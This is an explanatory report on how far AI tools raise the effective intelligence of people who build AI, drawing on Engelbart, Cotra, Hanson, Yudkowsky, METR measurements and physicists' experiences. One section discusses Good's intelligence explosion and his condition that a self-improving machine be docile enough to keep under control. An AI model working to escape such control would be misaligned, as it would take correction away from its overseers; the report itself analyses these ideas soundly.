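# How much working with AI can raise the effective intelligence of the people who build it

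## What it means to raise a builder's effective intelligence

AI builders are people who design, train or test AI systems, such as researchers and engineers at AI companies. They now do much of this work with AI. A model writes and debugs code, runs experiments or reads through results, and they direct it and check its output. Whether this makes them more capable, and by how much, depends a good deal on what counts as capability. This report is about effective intelligence, which is what a person can work out and get done with the tools, methods and training available to them, as opposed to unaided ability, which is what the same person can do without the tools.

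Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, drew this distinction in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office. He defined augmenting intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. That could mean understanding or solving problems faster or better, gaining some understanding of problems that had been too complex, or solving ones that had seemed insoluble. He doubted that intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness at the time.

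### A person and their tools as one system

People rarely tackle a hard problem with their natural abilities alone. Engelbart listed four things that they also use, which he called augmentation means. Artifacts are physical objects for handling materials or symbols. Language, broadly defined, covers the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols attached to them. Methodology is the set of procedures and strategies a person uses to solve problems, and training prepares them to use the other three. He treated the trained person and these means as a single system, which he called H-LAM/T (Human using Language, Artifacts, Methodology, in which he is Trained). On this view, the whole system writes a memo or designs a building, so anyone who wants better memos should study the whole system.

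Skills within the system form a hierarchy. Pencil strokes make up letters, letters make up text, and writing text is one step in organising a committee or changing a policy. A change low down can therefore spread upwards. Engelbart illustrated this with an imaginary typewriter that retypes any line of an old draft when the writer sweeps a stylus over it. This small convenience, roughly copy and paste, makes rearranging a draft almost effortless, so the writer can put down thoughts in any order and sort them afterwards. They can then work with a more complicated argument, which makes it worth keeping more elaborate notes and files, and these support still more complicated work. Change can also spread downwards, when a new high-level skill gives a use to a lower one that had gone unused.

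Engelbart's team tested the idea in reverse by fastening a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower and less precise, had to be larger when they hurried, and tired the arm. Engelbart suggested that a civilisation with no better pen would have kept its records differently and so organised its commerce and government differently, and that its people would have attempted fewer long calculations. These broader effects are conjecture, since the experiment tested only handwriting. He conceded that no existing theory could evaluate the performance of such a system, so improving it would take experiments.

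Raising a builder's effective intelligence doesn't require a better brain. In slides on Engelbart's report, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2015) notes that most people find it hard to multiply 427 by 784 in their heads but easy with pencil and paper. He remarks that it seems strange on the face of it that wood pulp and graphite should add to intellectual capability. Engelbart at first rejected the phrase "intelligence amplifier", which he credited to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, because it suggested making people cleverer. He later accepted it on the understanding that he was not trying to raise native intelligence, and that "what possesses the amplified intelligence" is the system of person and means together.

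The person may change too, because training is one of the four means, and what they learn stays with them. Someone who has learned long multiplication on paper still knows the method without the paper, even if they can't multiply large numbers in their head.

### Three routes and three kinds of gain

Engelbart divided the processes in his system into those that happen in the human, those that happen in the artifact, and those that combine the two, which he called composite. AI can help a builder with all three kinds.

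AI can improve a builder's own ability by teaching them. For example, an engineer might ask a model why a training run became unstable, understand the explanation, and recognise the same pattern unaided the next time.

AI can assist while the person works, which is a composite process. Engelbart described an architect at a screen with a computer he called the "clerk". The architect places walls, changes his mind and asks for another view, and the clerk calculates that a window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect still makes every design decision, but with information he would otherwise have lacked or spent days obtaining. An AI builder who works through an experiment with a model, each correcting the other, is in much the same position.

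AI can also take over whole tasks, as when a builder describes a program and the model writes it. The builder usually still has to choose the task, describe it and judge the result. This draws on what Engelbart called executive capability, the skill of calling on the right sub-processes in the right order. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, warns in a note on its own tests that people can't yet hand over tasks of a given length to a model that succeeds at them half the time. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. Halving the number of human interventions also doesn't halve the human labour, because the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

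The gains also come in three kinds. Speed means getting the same result, to the same standard, in less time. Reach means doing work that the person could not have done at all without the AI. Retained skill is what a person can still do, or do better, once the AI is gone. Engelbart's definition covers the first two but does not treat the third separately, perhaps because nobody in 1962 expected to lose access to their tools.

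A builder's effective intelligence can rise while her retained skill falls. In an invented example, an engineer needs ten hours to build a tool that sorts failed training runs by cause. With AI she builds it in five. Some months later the AI is unavailable, and a similar job takes her eleven. She works twice as fast as before with AI, but about 9 percent slower without it. The five-hour figure matters more for next week's output, but the eleven-hour figure may be a better guide to whether she could find a mistake in the AI's code without the AI's help.

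A model used as a tutor might instead lengthen the first job to twelve hours and shorten the next unaided one to eight. These figures don't measure reach, because the engineer could already do the job without AI. Suppose she also uses AI to write a program for a type of chip she could not have programmed on her own. Her speedup can't be calculated, because there is no unaided time to compare against, but the gain may be worth more to her employer than the five hours saved.

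Even this simple case is hard to measure. The five hours must include the time she spends writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and fixing parts of it by hand. METR lists all of these as necessary for turning test results into an estimate of research speedup. The eleven hours don't by themselves show that the AI is to blame. She may be out of practice at that sort of job, and finding out would require a second engineer who spent the same months without AI. It also matters what the model could have done alone. If it would have built an equally good tool without her, the gain comes from the model alone. The term "human-AI synergy" applies only when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

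### From one researcher to a whole company

Three measures of how much AI helps a company build AI are easily confused. Coding speedup is the factor by which AI raises the amount of code a person produces per hour spent coding. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises one researcher's useful output, with computing power held fixed. It covers thinking, writing and running experiments as well as coding. Research speedup is the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of AI progress at the company.

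Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, defines a researcher uplift of three as AI being as useful as having all researchers work three times as fast at everything they do (Kwa, 2026). He calls this serial uplift, to distinguish it from parallel uplift, in which AI is as useful as having three times as many researchers. Extra researchers can pursue more ideas at once, but they do little to speed up a series of experiments in which each depends on the result of the last. Researcher uplift without further qualification means the serial kind.

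Uplift can be large while the research speedup is modest, because AI progress also depends on computing power, which doesn't grow when people work faster. If AI triples the working speed of everyone on a team and the company buys no new chips, the team has the code for its next experiment ready in a third of the time, but then waits for a turn on the same machines. The researchers can use the wait to choose better experiments and waste fewer runs, so progress speeds up, but by less than a factor of three because computing power is a bottleneck. Kwa calculates that, under one proposed weighting of labour against computing power, a researcher uplift of 2.83 would give a research speedup of about 1.77, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

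Figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are even further apart. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company's internal research and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them around 12 times as productive, while the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The 12 comes from informal polls and interviews in which people judged their own productivity, and AI may not account for all of the doubling in pace, so the gap between the two figures can't be read as the size of the bottleneck.

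### How to put a number on the pace of progress

Measuring whether progress has doubled in pace requires a scale that stays usable for years. A single benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a score, does not last that long because early models score near zero and later ones near 100 percent. At both ends, the scores no longer separate a good model from a better one. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI maintains a widely used index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks.

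The technique comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates three quantities together from all the available scores: a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. They are tied together by one formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and a more capable model should score higher. The slope determines how sharply the score rises around that point. For example, with the index's WeirdML and ARC-AGI benchmarks both at a difficulty of 145.4, a model with a capability of 150 should score 59 percent on WeirdML, where the slope is shallow, and 72 percent on ARC-AGI, where it is steep. The index can still compare two models that never took the same test if other models took both tests, because those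 models' scores establish the tests' relative difficulty.

Epoch AI chose the index's scale arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. Only the differences between scores, and changes in how fast new models gain points, are meaningful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports that estimated capabilities rose in a straight line over time, even though the method doesn't use release dates or computing power. The trend is steady, so a change of pace is easy to see. If each year's new models begin to gain twice as many points as before, progress has doubled in pace by this measure. METR's figure for Anthropic is based on the company's own version of the index.

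The measure has known weaknesses. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and the index then overstates its ability. Equal gains on the index also need not correspond to equal gains in anything else. When the index was launched, a 5-point gain went with roughly a doubling in the length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate. Finally, the index scores only models, not the effective intelligence of their builders, so a steeper rise in scores could come from more capable builders, from the same builders with better machines, or from more chips.

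### Good's argument and the period before it

In the best-known argument about AI that improves AI, human builders are needed only until the first ultraintelligent machine exists. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good, defines such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good argued that the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that people would not need to invent anything after the first such machine.

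Good attached a condition to that last sentence: provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under ...". Later writers often drop this condition. For example, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the passage but stops just before it. The condition changes the claim considerably, because people can safely stop inventing only if the machine will help them control it. Yudkowsky also separates Good's thesis, which requires a machine smarter than every human, from the looser idea that technology or the economy will speed up, which does not.

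Good's question differs from the one about builders because his argument starts with a machine that already outdoes every human at everything intellectual. From then on, a person's effective intelligence has no bearing on how fast the machines improve. AI companies say they are at an earlier stage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It defines recursive self-improvement as the point at which a system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." The Indian Express reports that METR's investigation found human researchers still in control of the work, with much of the acceleration coming from their use of AI as a research assistant. That is much closer to Engelbart's architect and his clerk. Engelbart wanted to equip programmers first, so that early gains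 could help produce later ones.

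## The case for a large gain that builds on itself

### A team that improves its own tools

Engelbart had practical reasons for starting with programmers. They can work on large, realistic problems alone, their material is precise enough for a computer to process, and anyone can check a program by running it. But he emphasized most that the people in his laboratory would be writing programs too. They would be "developing better tools for a class to which they themselves belong", so they could use any improvement in the same work that had produced it. By 1968, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he was presenting this approach as "bootstrapping".

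He proposed assigning a group of four to six people to get better at their own job. They would begin with simple aids for writing and rearranging notes and work up to programming as a whole. He wanted the first improvements to be quick and rough, partly because the team might discover that some of its early ideas were obsolete. He saw no need for elaborate measurement at the start, because if the plan worked, the team would plainly be faster at building a program to a given specification or finding the flaws in someone else's. If nobody could see a gain after about a year, the team would then need a more scientific approach.

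Engelbart did get a laboratory, and in 1968 his team showed about 1,000 computer professionals a working mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, says he knows of no one who has come closer to a team that uses its tools to improve its tools so quickly that it outpaces everyone else. He adds that Engelbart never suggested his team could get that far, and it didn't. One small laboratory with 1960s computers is limited evidence, but it shows that using tools to improve tools can produce remarkable inventions without giving the team a runaway lead. Anyone who expects more from AI needs a reason to think AI is a different kind of tool.

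### Cotra's delegation loop

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra argues for a large gain that builds on itself in Planned Obsolescence's *AIs accelerating AI research*, written in the GPT-4 era. She concedes that calculators, search engines and better programming languages all made researchers more productive. But she argues that language models could help more, and with a broader range of work, and that this help could keep increasing massively with each jump in scale.

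Cotra finds the usual picture of Good's intelligence explosion too all-or-nothing, because it has people doing all the research up to a certain point and a machine doing all of it afterwards. In her version the acceleration starts much earlier and proceeds in rounds:

1. Researchers delegate to the current models whatever those models can usefully do. At first this is a small fraction of the work, such as writing simple code and troubleshooting bugs.
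2. The help makes the next generation of models somewhat easier to design and train, so it arrives sooner.
3. The new models can handle harder tasks, and more kinds of task. Researchers delegate more, and the generation after that gets a bigger boost than the last one did.
4. If the process runs for enough rounds without hitting "fundamental blockers", AI systems end up doing all the work of designing better AI systems.

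Until the last step, people still choose what to delegate and do the rest themselves. The loop therefore raises the effective intelligence of AI builders with each round, until they have almost nothing left to add. In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra set that point where the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 percent.

She acknowledged that her original evidence was anecdotal. She knew several researchers who had begun to delegate simple tasks to AI, and one who put off coding for six hours when ChatGPT went down. Delegation has since become routine. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop with participants from AI companies, government and universities. It found that with each new generation of models, researchers hand over tasks that previously needed a person. One company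 employee had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

The tasks that models can complete have also become longer. According to METR's figures, reported by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Import AI 455* (2026), models in 2022 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about 30 seconds. That length rose to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026.

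All this is good evidence that researchers delegate more work to each generation of AI, but weaker evidence that delegating brings the next generation sooner, because AI companies were also buying many more chips over the same years.

### Faster experiments without original machines

Cotra's argument leaves open which tasks matter most. In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, the AI researcher Daniel Paleka argues that ordinary tasks are enough. He claims that speeding up AI researchers would bring large gains, and that companies can get those gains without inventing anything new in machine learning. They need to shorten the feedback loop, the time between having an idea and seeing whether it works.

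A hypothetical experiment shows where each task on his list saves time. A researcher suspects that a small model would learn arithmetic better if it were trained on easy problems first.

- **Writing the code.** The AI turns her instructions, whether detailed or rough, into a working program, and she gets back the day or two she would have spent writing it.
- **Working out what she meant.** She never defined "easy". If the AI correctly takes it to mean fewer digits, she avoids either writing a long specification or throwing away a first version.
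- **Learning her habits.** After several projects together, the AI knows that she always wants a comparison run with the problems in random order, and sets one up without being asked.
- **Running the experiment.** When a run stops at two in the morning because of a wrong file path, the AI corrects the path and restarts it, so she doesn't lose the night.
- **Checking for bugs.** A slip in the sorting code would put the hard problems first. She might then wait days for a meaningless result and drop a good idea because of it.
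- **Spotting anomalies in the data.** The AI notices that some of the problems include their own answers, which would otherwise have taken her another round of experiments to discover.
- **Watching the run.** If the model stops learning in the second hour, she hears about it then and can stop the run, instead of finding out on the third day.

Suppose AI cuts the time a researcher needs to turn an idea into a result from ten days to four. In a hundred days she can complete 25 experiments in sequence instead of 10, and the AI does not have to come up with any of the ideas. This increase in speed is serial uplift in Kwa's sense, although any wait for chips would reduce it.

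Paleka also explains why companies can train models for these tasks more easily than for original research. To train a model to have good ideas, a company needs to know which ideas were good, and that information is sparse and arrives long after the idea. For the tasks on his list, companies can generate many examples with a clear measure of success. They can also record what their own researchers type and train models to imitate it. He adds that these tasks take up a significant amount of a researcher's time, and that hiring engineers to do them creates extra communication. His account of where the time goes is plausible, but he gives no measurements, and the size of the gains depends on how much of a project these tasks take up.

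### Teams that work on their tools, and skills that multiply

Some software teams now work much as Engelbart planned. In *Hyperproductivity*, Steve Newman (2025) describes teams that leave the direct work to AI and spend their own time improving how the AI does it. They try to improve their productivity every week. Newman, a co-founder of Google Docs who writes the newsletter *Second Thoughts*, knew of at least three such teams.

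One of his examples is the entrepreneur Jesse Vincent, who built a tool called Superpowers around Anthropic's Claude. It contains "skills", which are written instructions for jobs such as brainstorming a design or tracing the cause of a bug. One of the first was a skill for creating skills. When Vincent wants a new skill, he describes it and Claude writes it. Claude then tests the skill by finding a task it fails without the skill and checking that it succeeds with it. At Microsoft, Brian Krabach leads work on Amplifier, a toolkit that turns a description of how to think through a task into a working tool. Many of the tools his team builds with Amplifier are improvements to Amplifier itself.

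People improve the methodology around Claude, in Engelbart's sense of the word, by turning their own expertise into procedures that the model can follow. Claude itself does not change, so this kind of loop can repeat every week, while Cotra's can repeat only when there is a new model.

Newman is cautious about how far the gain extends. As far as he knew, all the teams were working on small, new projects, and the oldest and largest project the Amplifier team had reported was Amplifier itself. The teams also choose tasks that suit their tools, and they may simply be exceptional people. He gives no measured speedup. The handful of reports he had in November 2025 suggested that the leading AI companies were not yet working this way.

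In Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, Newman makes another argument that bears on how large the gain could be. Some people in any profession accomplish far more than others, and he suggests this is partly because advantages multiply. A weaker programmer might plan twice as many steps and take twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long. On a larger project with a third level of planning, the same disadvantage at that level would make it take eight times as long.

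Newman illustrates this with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. How far does the fly travel? You can work out each leg of the fly's journey and add up an infinite series. A quicker way is to notice that the cyclists meet after one hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Both methods are correct, but someone who misses the short one has to work through more steps, including a hard one.

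On Newman's account, ability matters most for work that is complex, difficult and new, as much AI research is. If AI helps a builder find a shorter plan and also carry out each step faster, the two gains multiply. But the argument is about differences between people, and it applies fully to help from AI only if the AI improves the plan. AI help with the tasks on Paleka's list mostly speeds up the steps, so it would bring only part of this gain.

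Newman didn't know whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at developing AI. The lower figure would apply if progress depends on a steady run of small successes, and the higher one if people keep missing breakthroughs that the existing data would support. He also expected the time and cost of training runs to limit the gain.

### Can poor researchers speed up research?

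An obvious objection is that today's models are not good researchers, so they can't do much to speed up research. The premise still has support from AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which draws on two case studies from 2026 and contrasts open-ended research with the narrow, easily checked tasks on which agents now make progress.

Paleka replies that testing whether AI can complete a research project alone gives little idea of how much faster a person completes one with AI. An assistant who couldn't run a laboratory can still double the lab's output by preparing every experiment overnight. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the useful output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

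Anthropic considers a stronger objection than Paleka does, that its models may never learn to choose good research problems. It answers that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic estimates that setting direction makes up less than 10% of the work. If people spend most of their time setting direction and Claude handles the rest, each person can direct far more work than before. The company also has early evidence that Claude's research judgement is improving.

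These replies refute the strong form of the objection, since a model plainly doesn't have to be a good researcher to save a good researcher time. But they don't show that the gain is large. Paleka's title is too strong, because a model with good ideas of its own would surely speed up research more than one without. The figure for setting direction comes from Anthropic, which sells the models in question, and a small share of the hours could still account for much of the value. Newman's reasoning implies that a poor choice of direction makes all the later work take longer.

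### What has to be true

For the gain to be large and to keep building on itself, three conditions have to hold.

Delegating work to AI saves much time only if checking the result is much faster than doing the work. If a task takes five hours by hand and checking the AI's version takes four, delegating it saves at most an hour. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 models will manage software projects that would take a person years, but only where the result is easy and cheap to verify and the work needs little novelty. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck, and Claude now also reviews every proposed change. The company tested this review on past changes and found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, so people would still have had to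 find the rest.

The gain can be large only if the work left to people stays a small share of each project. If setting direction takes 5 percent of a project and AI makes everything else instant, the project goes 20 times as fast. If it takes 30 percent, the project goes a little over three times as fast. The share may also grow, since Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, and someone has to choose among them. Toner and colleagues describe a related possibility, the "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make. Progress could still be very rapid in that case, but Cotra's loop would never reach its last step.

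For the total gain to be large, the gain from each round must not shrink too fast. If every round makes research 20 percent faster, ten rounds make it about six times as fast. If the first round adds 20 percent but each later round adds half as much as the one before, research never becomes one and a half times as fast. Toner and colleagues call these outcomes "explosion" and "fizzle", and the experts at their workshop disagreed about which was more likely. The research group Forethought argues from empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. However, it assumes that AI has already automated AI research, whereas people still do part of the work in most of Cotra's rounds.

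## The case for a small gain

One of several arguments against a large gain also starts with Engelbart's laboratory. The arguments are largely independent, and people who accept one may reject the others.

### Thousands of small insights

In November 2008, Robin Hanson asked readers of his blog to imagine a company called UberTool. His posts opened a long exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson starts from the fact that people use tools to make other tools, which sometimes help improve the first ones. When this loop is short and each tool greatly improves the next, the whole set can get better very fast. But he notes that these bursts usually run out, and that at most three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

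UberTool's managers believe they have found a set of tools that will keep improving. They plan to spend millions on these tools, sell a few minor patents, and reserve the main improvements for their own tool developers. They plan to continue until the company's costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

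Engelbart's team was the closest real case to UberTool that Hanson knew of, and it had the skill and foresight that UberTool would need. But Hanson's *Friendly Teams* (2008) recounts that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Their tools don't seem to have made them radically productive, even at improving their tools. Hanson doubts that they were missing some key idea, and thinks that even seeing modern software would hardly have helped Engelbart. A useful tool also needs thousands of small insights, such as what a word processor should do when a user pastes a table into a footnote. These insights usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use the tool.

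Some commenters replied that computing as a whole did what Engelbart had hoped. One asked how anyone could lay out the next generation of processors without using the current one. Another pointed out that getting from the mouse to Windows XP took advanced factories, a lot of money and tens of thousands of hours of skilled labour, so it had to be the work of a whole society.

The readers are right about computing, but they concede Hanson's main point that the gain went to everyone rather than to a single team. He wasn't arguing that tools do little for their users. When Yudkowsky suggested that a computer gives its user an advantage of about 10 percent, Hanson asked whether he really believed that office workers with modern tools had so small an advantage over those of the 1950s. An AI company also differs from a lone laboratory. Its models learn from what millions of people have written,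 so they start with many of the small insights, and its customers find more.

Hanson's argument is therefore more about the gap between companies than about how much any one builder gains. If he is right, rivals should speed up at roughly the same rate, because ideas leak and everyone draws on the same community. Leaks are also his main explanation for why the winners dominated less in farming and industry than at the origin of life. Evidence against him would be a company that kept its best model for its own staff and pulled further ahead with each generation.

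### Better tools, same brain

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but for a different reason. He expected a self-improving AI to far surpass everything else, perhaps within weeks or hours. He also thought that better tools did little to improve their users' most important abilities.

Yudkowsky begins with the part of thinking that people can't observe in themselves. Copy and paste helps a writer, but if Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20 percent becomes 2 percent. The rest of the work is coming up with good sentences and good arguments, and a better screen doesn't help with that. Yudkowsky suggests that the hard creative work "happens in the shower". He wrote that, as of 2008, no software could turn an average user into an Engelbart.

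Runaway growth requires each improvement to help produce the next. Yudkowsky compares the computer user to an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. If a programmer runs the compiler on its own code, it becomes faster but no better at finding improvements, so it speeds up only once. Even if it used the time it saved to search for more improvements, it would be 20 percent faster after one round, 24 percent after two and 24.8 percent after three, and would never pass 25 percent. Similarly, a person with a computer may look 20 percent more productive but be only 2 percent better at the thinking that leads to better computers. Yudkowsky adds that things might have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

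People have improved how they think through inventions such as writing and science. Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* treats these as shallow changes that left the brain itself running "untouched in the background", with the same parts as the brains of the first farmers. An AI that could redesign itself would have no such fixed part, so its improvements could make it better at improving itself. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky makes a related point about Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. All the data behind it come from "human neurons running at the same speed". He argues that progress should speed up if minds a million times faster did the engineering, though he declined to say by how much.

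He can consistently expect an explosion from machines and little from better-equipped people, because he thinks the outcome depends on whether the thing doing the improving also gets better. He also thinks recursion isn't enough by itself. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could revise its own rules of thumb, including its rules for making rules. It became champion at a war game and then ran out of useful changes to make. He wrote that a generation with an average IQ of 140 would have a huge effect on society, but that it wouldn't be an explosion because generations are 18 years apart.

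One reader objected that people think with the help of culture and machines, so anyone who looks only at the neurons misses the part that is changing. This is Engelbart's view of a person and their tools as one system. It is a fair point about what people can get done, but it leaves open how much of the hard thinking the tools improve.

A stronger reply is that language models, unlike the mouse, can help with creative work. Willison (2025) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who asked GPT-5 for help with a proof in quantum complexity theory. After five minutes it gave him a confident, plausible answer that he could tell was wrong. He explained why, it tried again, and after a few rounds it gave him something better. A 2025 model was thus already helping with some of the work that Yudkowsky said people do in the shower. Yudkowsky had allowed for this case, writing that it would be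 "a different story" if UberTool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the intellectual labour.

But if the model supplies the hard idea, much of the gain comes from the model, and Yudkowsky may still be right that the person's own thinking improves little. His argument implies that AI will save builders time on visible work such as typing and searching, but leave their own ideas about as good as before. Progress would then jump only when machines take over the thinking. The clearest evidence against this would be builders who, after working with AI, choose better experiments even without it.

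### Persuasive mistakes

Time spent on the model's mistakes also reduces the gain. The physicist Steve Hsu describes this problem in *How useful is AI for research?* (Hsu, 2026). He had asked GPT-5 to explain his 2014 paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics, a family of proposed changes to the standard theory, and it did so almost perfectly. It later suggested a way to test whether such changes are compatible with relativity, and he developed the suggestion into what he calls the first theoretical physics paper whose main idea came from an AI.

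Hsu compares the models to a brilliant but unreliable colleague. He worries less about calculation errors than about conceptual errors that are written persuasively and sound like published work. Models proposed sophisticated links to distant fields that sent him on "wild goose chases". These can cancel out a lot of saved time. If a model saves a physicist two days on each of four leads, but she spends eight days on a fifth before finding the flaw, she has saved no time overall.

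Hsu's remedy is to have one copy of a model produce each step and tell other copies to check it sceptically. He cites Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, who put several models through a loop of checking and revision and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Without the loop, the models typically solved one.

Hsu's own paper shows where this remedy can fail. Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, found that GPT-5's test detects the wrong property. It shows whether a theory's equations are local, meaning roughly that what happens at a point depends only on conditions there, but not whether the theory is nonlinear, which it was meant to detect. Two physicists had identified the correct test 35 years earlier. Oppenheim says in a blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), that he has no reason to doubt the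 mathematics. That may be why the AI checkers, Hsu and the journal's reviewers missed the mistake, since every line could be correct even though the test was the wrong one.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a similar method for economic theory, warns of the same weakness. If the model that proposes a step and the model that checks it share a false assumption, the second model misses the error. Checkers also raise false alarms, which a person has to sort through.

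Machines can take over much more of the checking in some fields than in others. In mathematics, a proof assistant can verify every step of a formal proof. *DualityCert* (2026) explains that physicists can't simply copy this because many central results in quantum field theory don't follow from a fixed set of axioms. Its checker uses the field's own consistency tests instead. Repeated feedback from the checker helped two models repair broken claims more often than in a single attempt, but the gains were modest, at 8.3 and 7.1 percentage points. Better models help too, but by October 2026 they had not removed the need for checking. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory and found that the strongest solved a substantial fraction but still made non-trivial errors.

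AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and physics in how easily results can be checked. A researcher can run a program to see whether it works, but a program that works may still measure the wrong thing. If checking is the main limit, builders should gain most on tasks with a quick and decisive test, and the share of their time spent on review should grow as models produce more. The argument would be much weaker if each result on open-ended questions also became quicker to check.

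### Waiting for computing power

Researchers have to wait for an experiment to run even when the idea behind it is correct. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, held in March 2024, before AI agents could do much of a researcher's work. The interviewers asked them to imagine their company replacing every employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its computing power grew only at the usual rate.

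Most of them said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. They guessed that with 900 times the labour, the company's overall progress might be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and stressed how unsure they were.

The same researchers also gave reasons to expect more. Small experiments cost little to run and are mostly held up by writing the code, so faster coding would allow many more of them. One researcher counted a badly chosen question as a kind of bug, because the team discovers the mistake only after running the experiment, and thought that avoiding all such bugs would save a great deal. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value and that abundant AI labour would find more of them. But one interviewee thought that people are already good at choosing experiments and that noisy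 results limit how much better anyone can get. Small experiments can also mislead, because some methods work only at scale. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers helped with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might have done nothing for GPT-2.

The interviews covered only five people, recruited through the interviewers' own contacts, and Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The bottom of their range already looks low, since the pace at Anthropic has about doubled with people still doing part of the work, even if AI explains only some of that increase. The interviews are more useful for suggesting that, as AI improves, researcher uplift will increasingly exceed research speedup, and that a company will get more from its AI if it also buys chips. The size of the gap between uplift and speedup depends on how much choosing better experiments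 can substitute for running more of them.

### Slow organisations

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) predicts that AI will keep improving quickly, but that it will transform society only as fast as people and institutions change. The paper gives the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks.

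They treat a bottleneck as only the "starting point" of analysis. The next step is to ask whether anyone can widen it, for instance by testing drugs partly in computer simulations. They criticise both people who assume that superintelligence will remove all such obstacles and people who treat existing institutions as fixed.

Their argument is mainly about society at large, and it applies less well inside an AI company. No regulator has to approve an experiment on a small language model, and staff can try a new model the day it is ready. Newman's hyperproductive teams reorganised all their work around AI without waiting for anyone. But large companies still have layers of approval and disagreements over who gets the chips. One of Forethought's interviewees said that executives are a bottleneck for information and that parts of companies are busy with work of questionable value. The interviewee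 expected large gains if AI workers could solve these problems, but suspected that the exceptional experiments behind most progress get done anyway.

If organisation is the main constraint, small new teams should gain more than large established ones from the same model. A company's output should also lag behind improvements in its models, and catch up as the company changes how it reviews work and makes decisions. If a large company sped up as soon as a new model arrived, without making such changes, that would count against organisation being the main constraint.

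### Ideas that get harder to find

A company could remove all these obstacles and still slow down, because the remaining problems are harder. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad makes this one of his main objections to an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in shallow water and take any bait. Those that remain are warier and swim deeper, so each catch takes longer than the last.

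Thorstad gives examples of research getting harder in several fields. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval for more than forty new drugs in the United States for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they won approval for less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. The chip industry had to put vastly more people and money into research to keep Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, because that research became 18 times less productive. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problem rather than the researcher, so a company can't escape it by giving the work to an AI.

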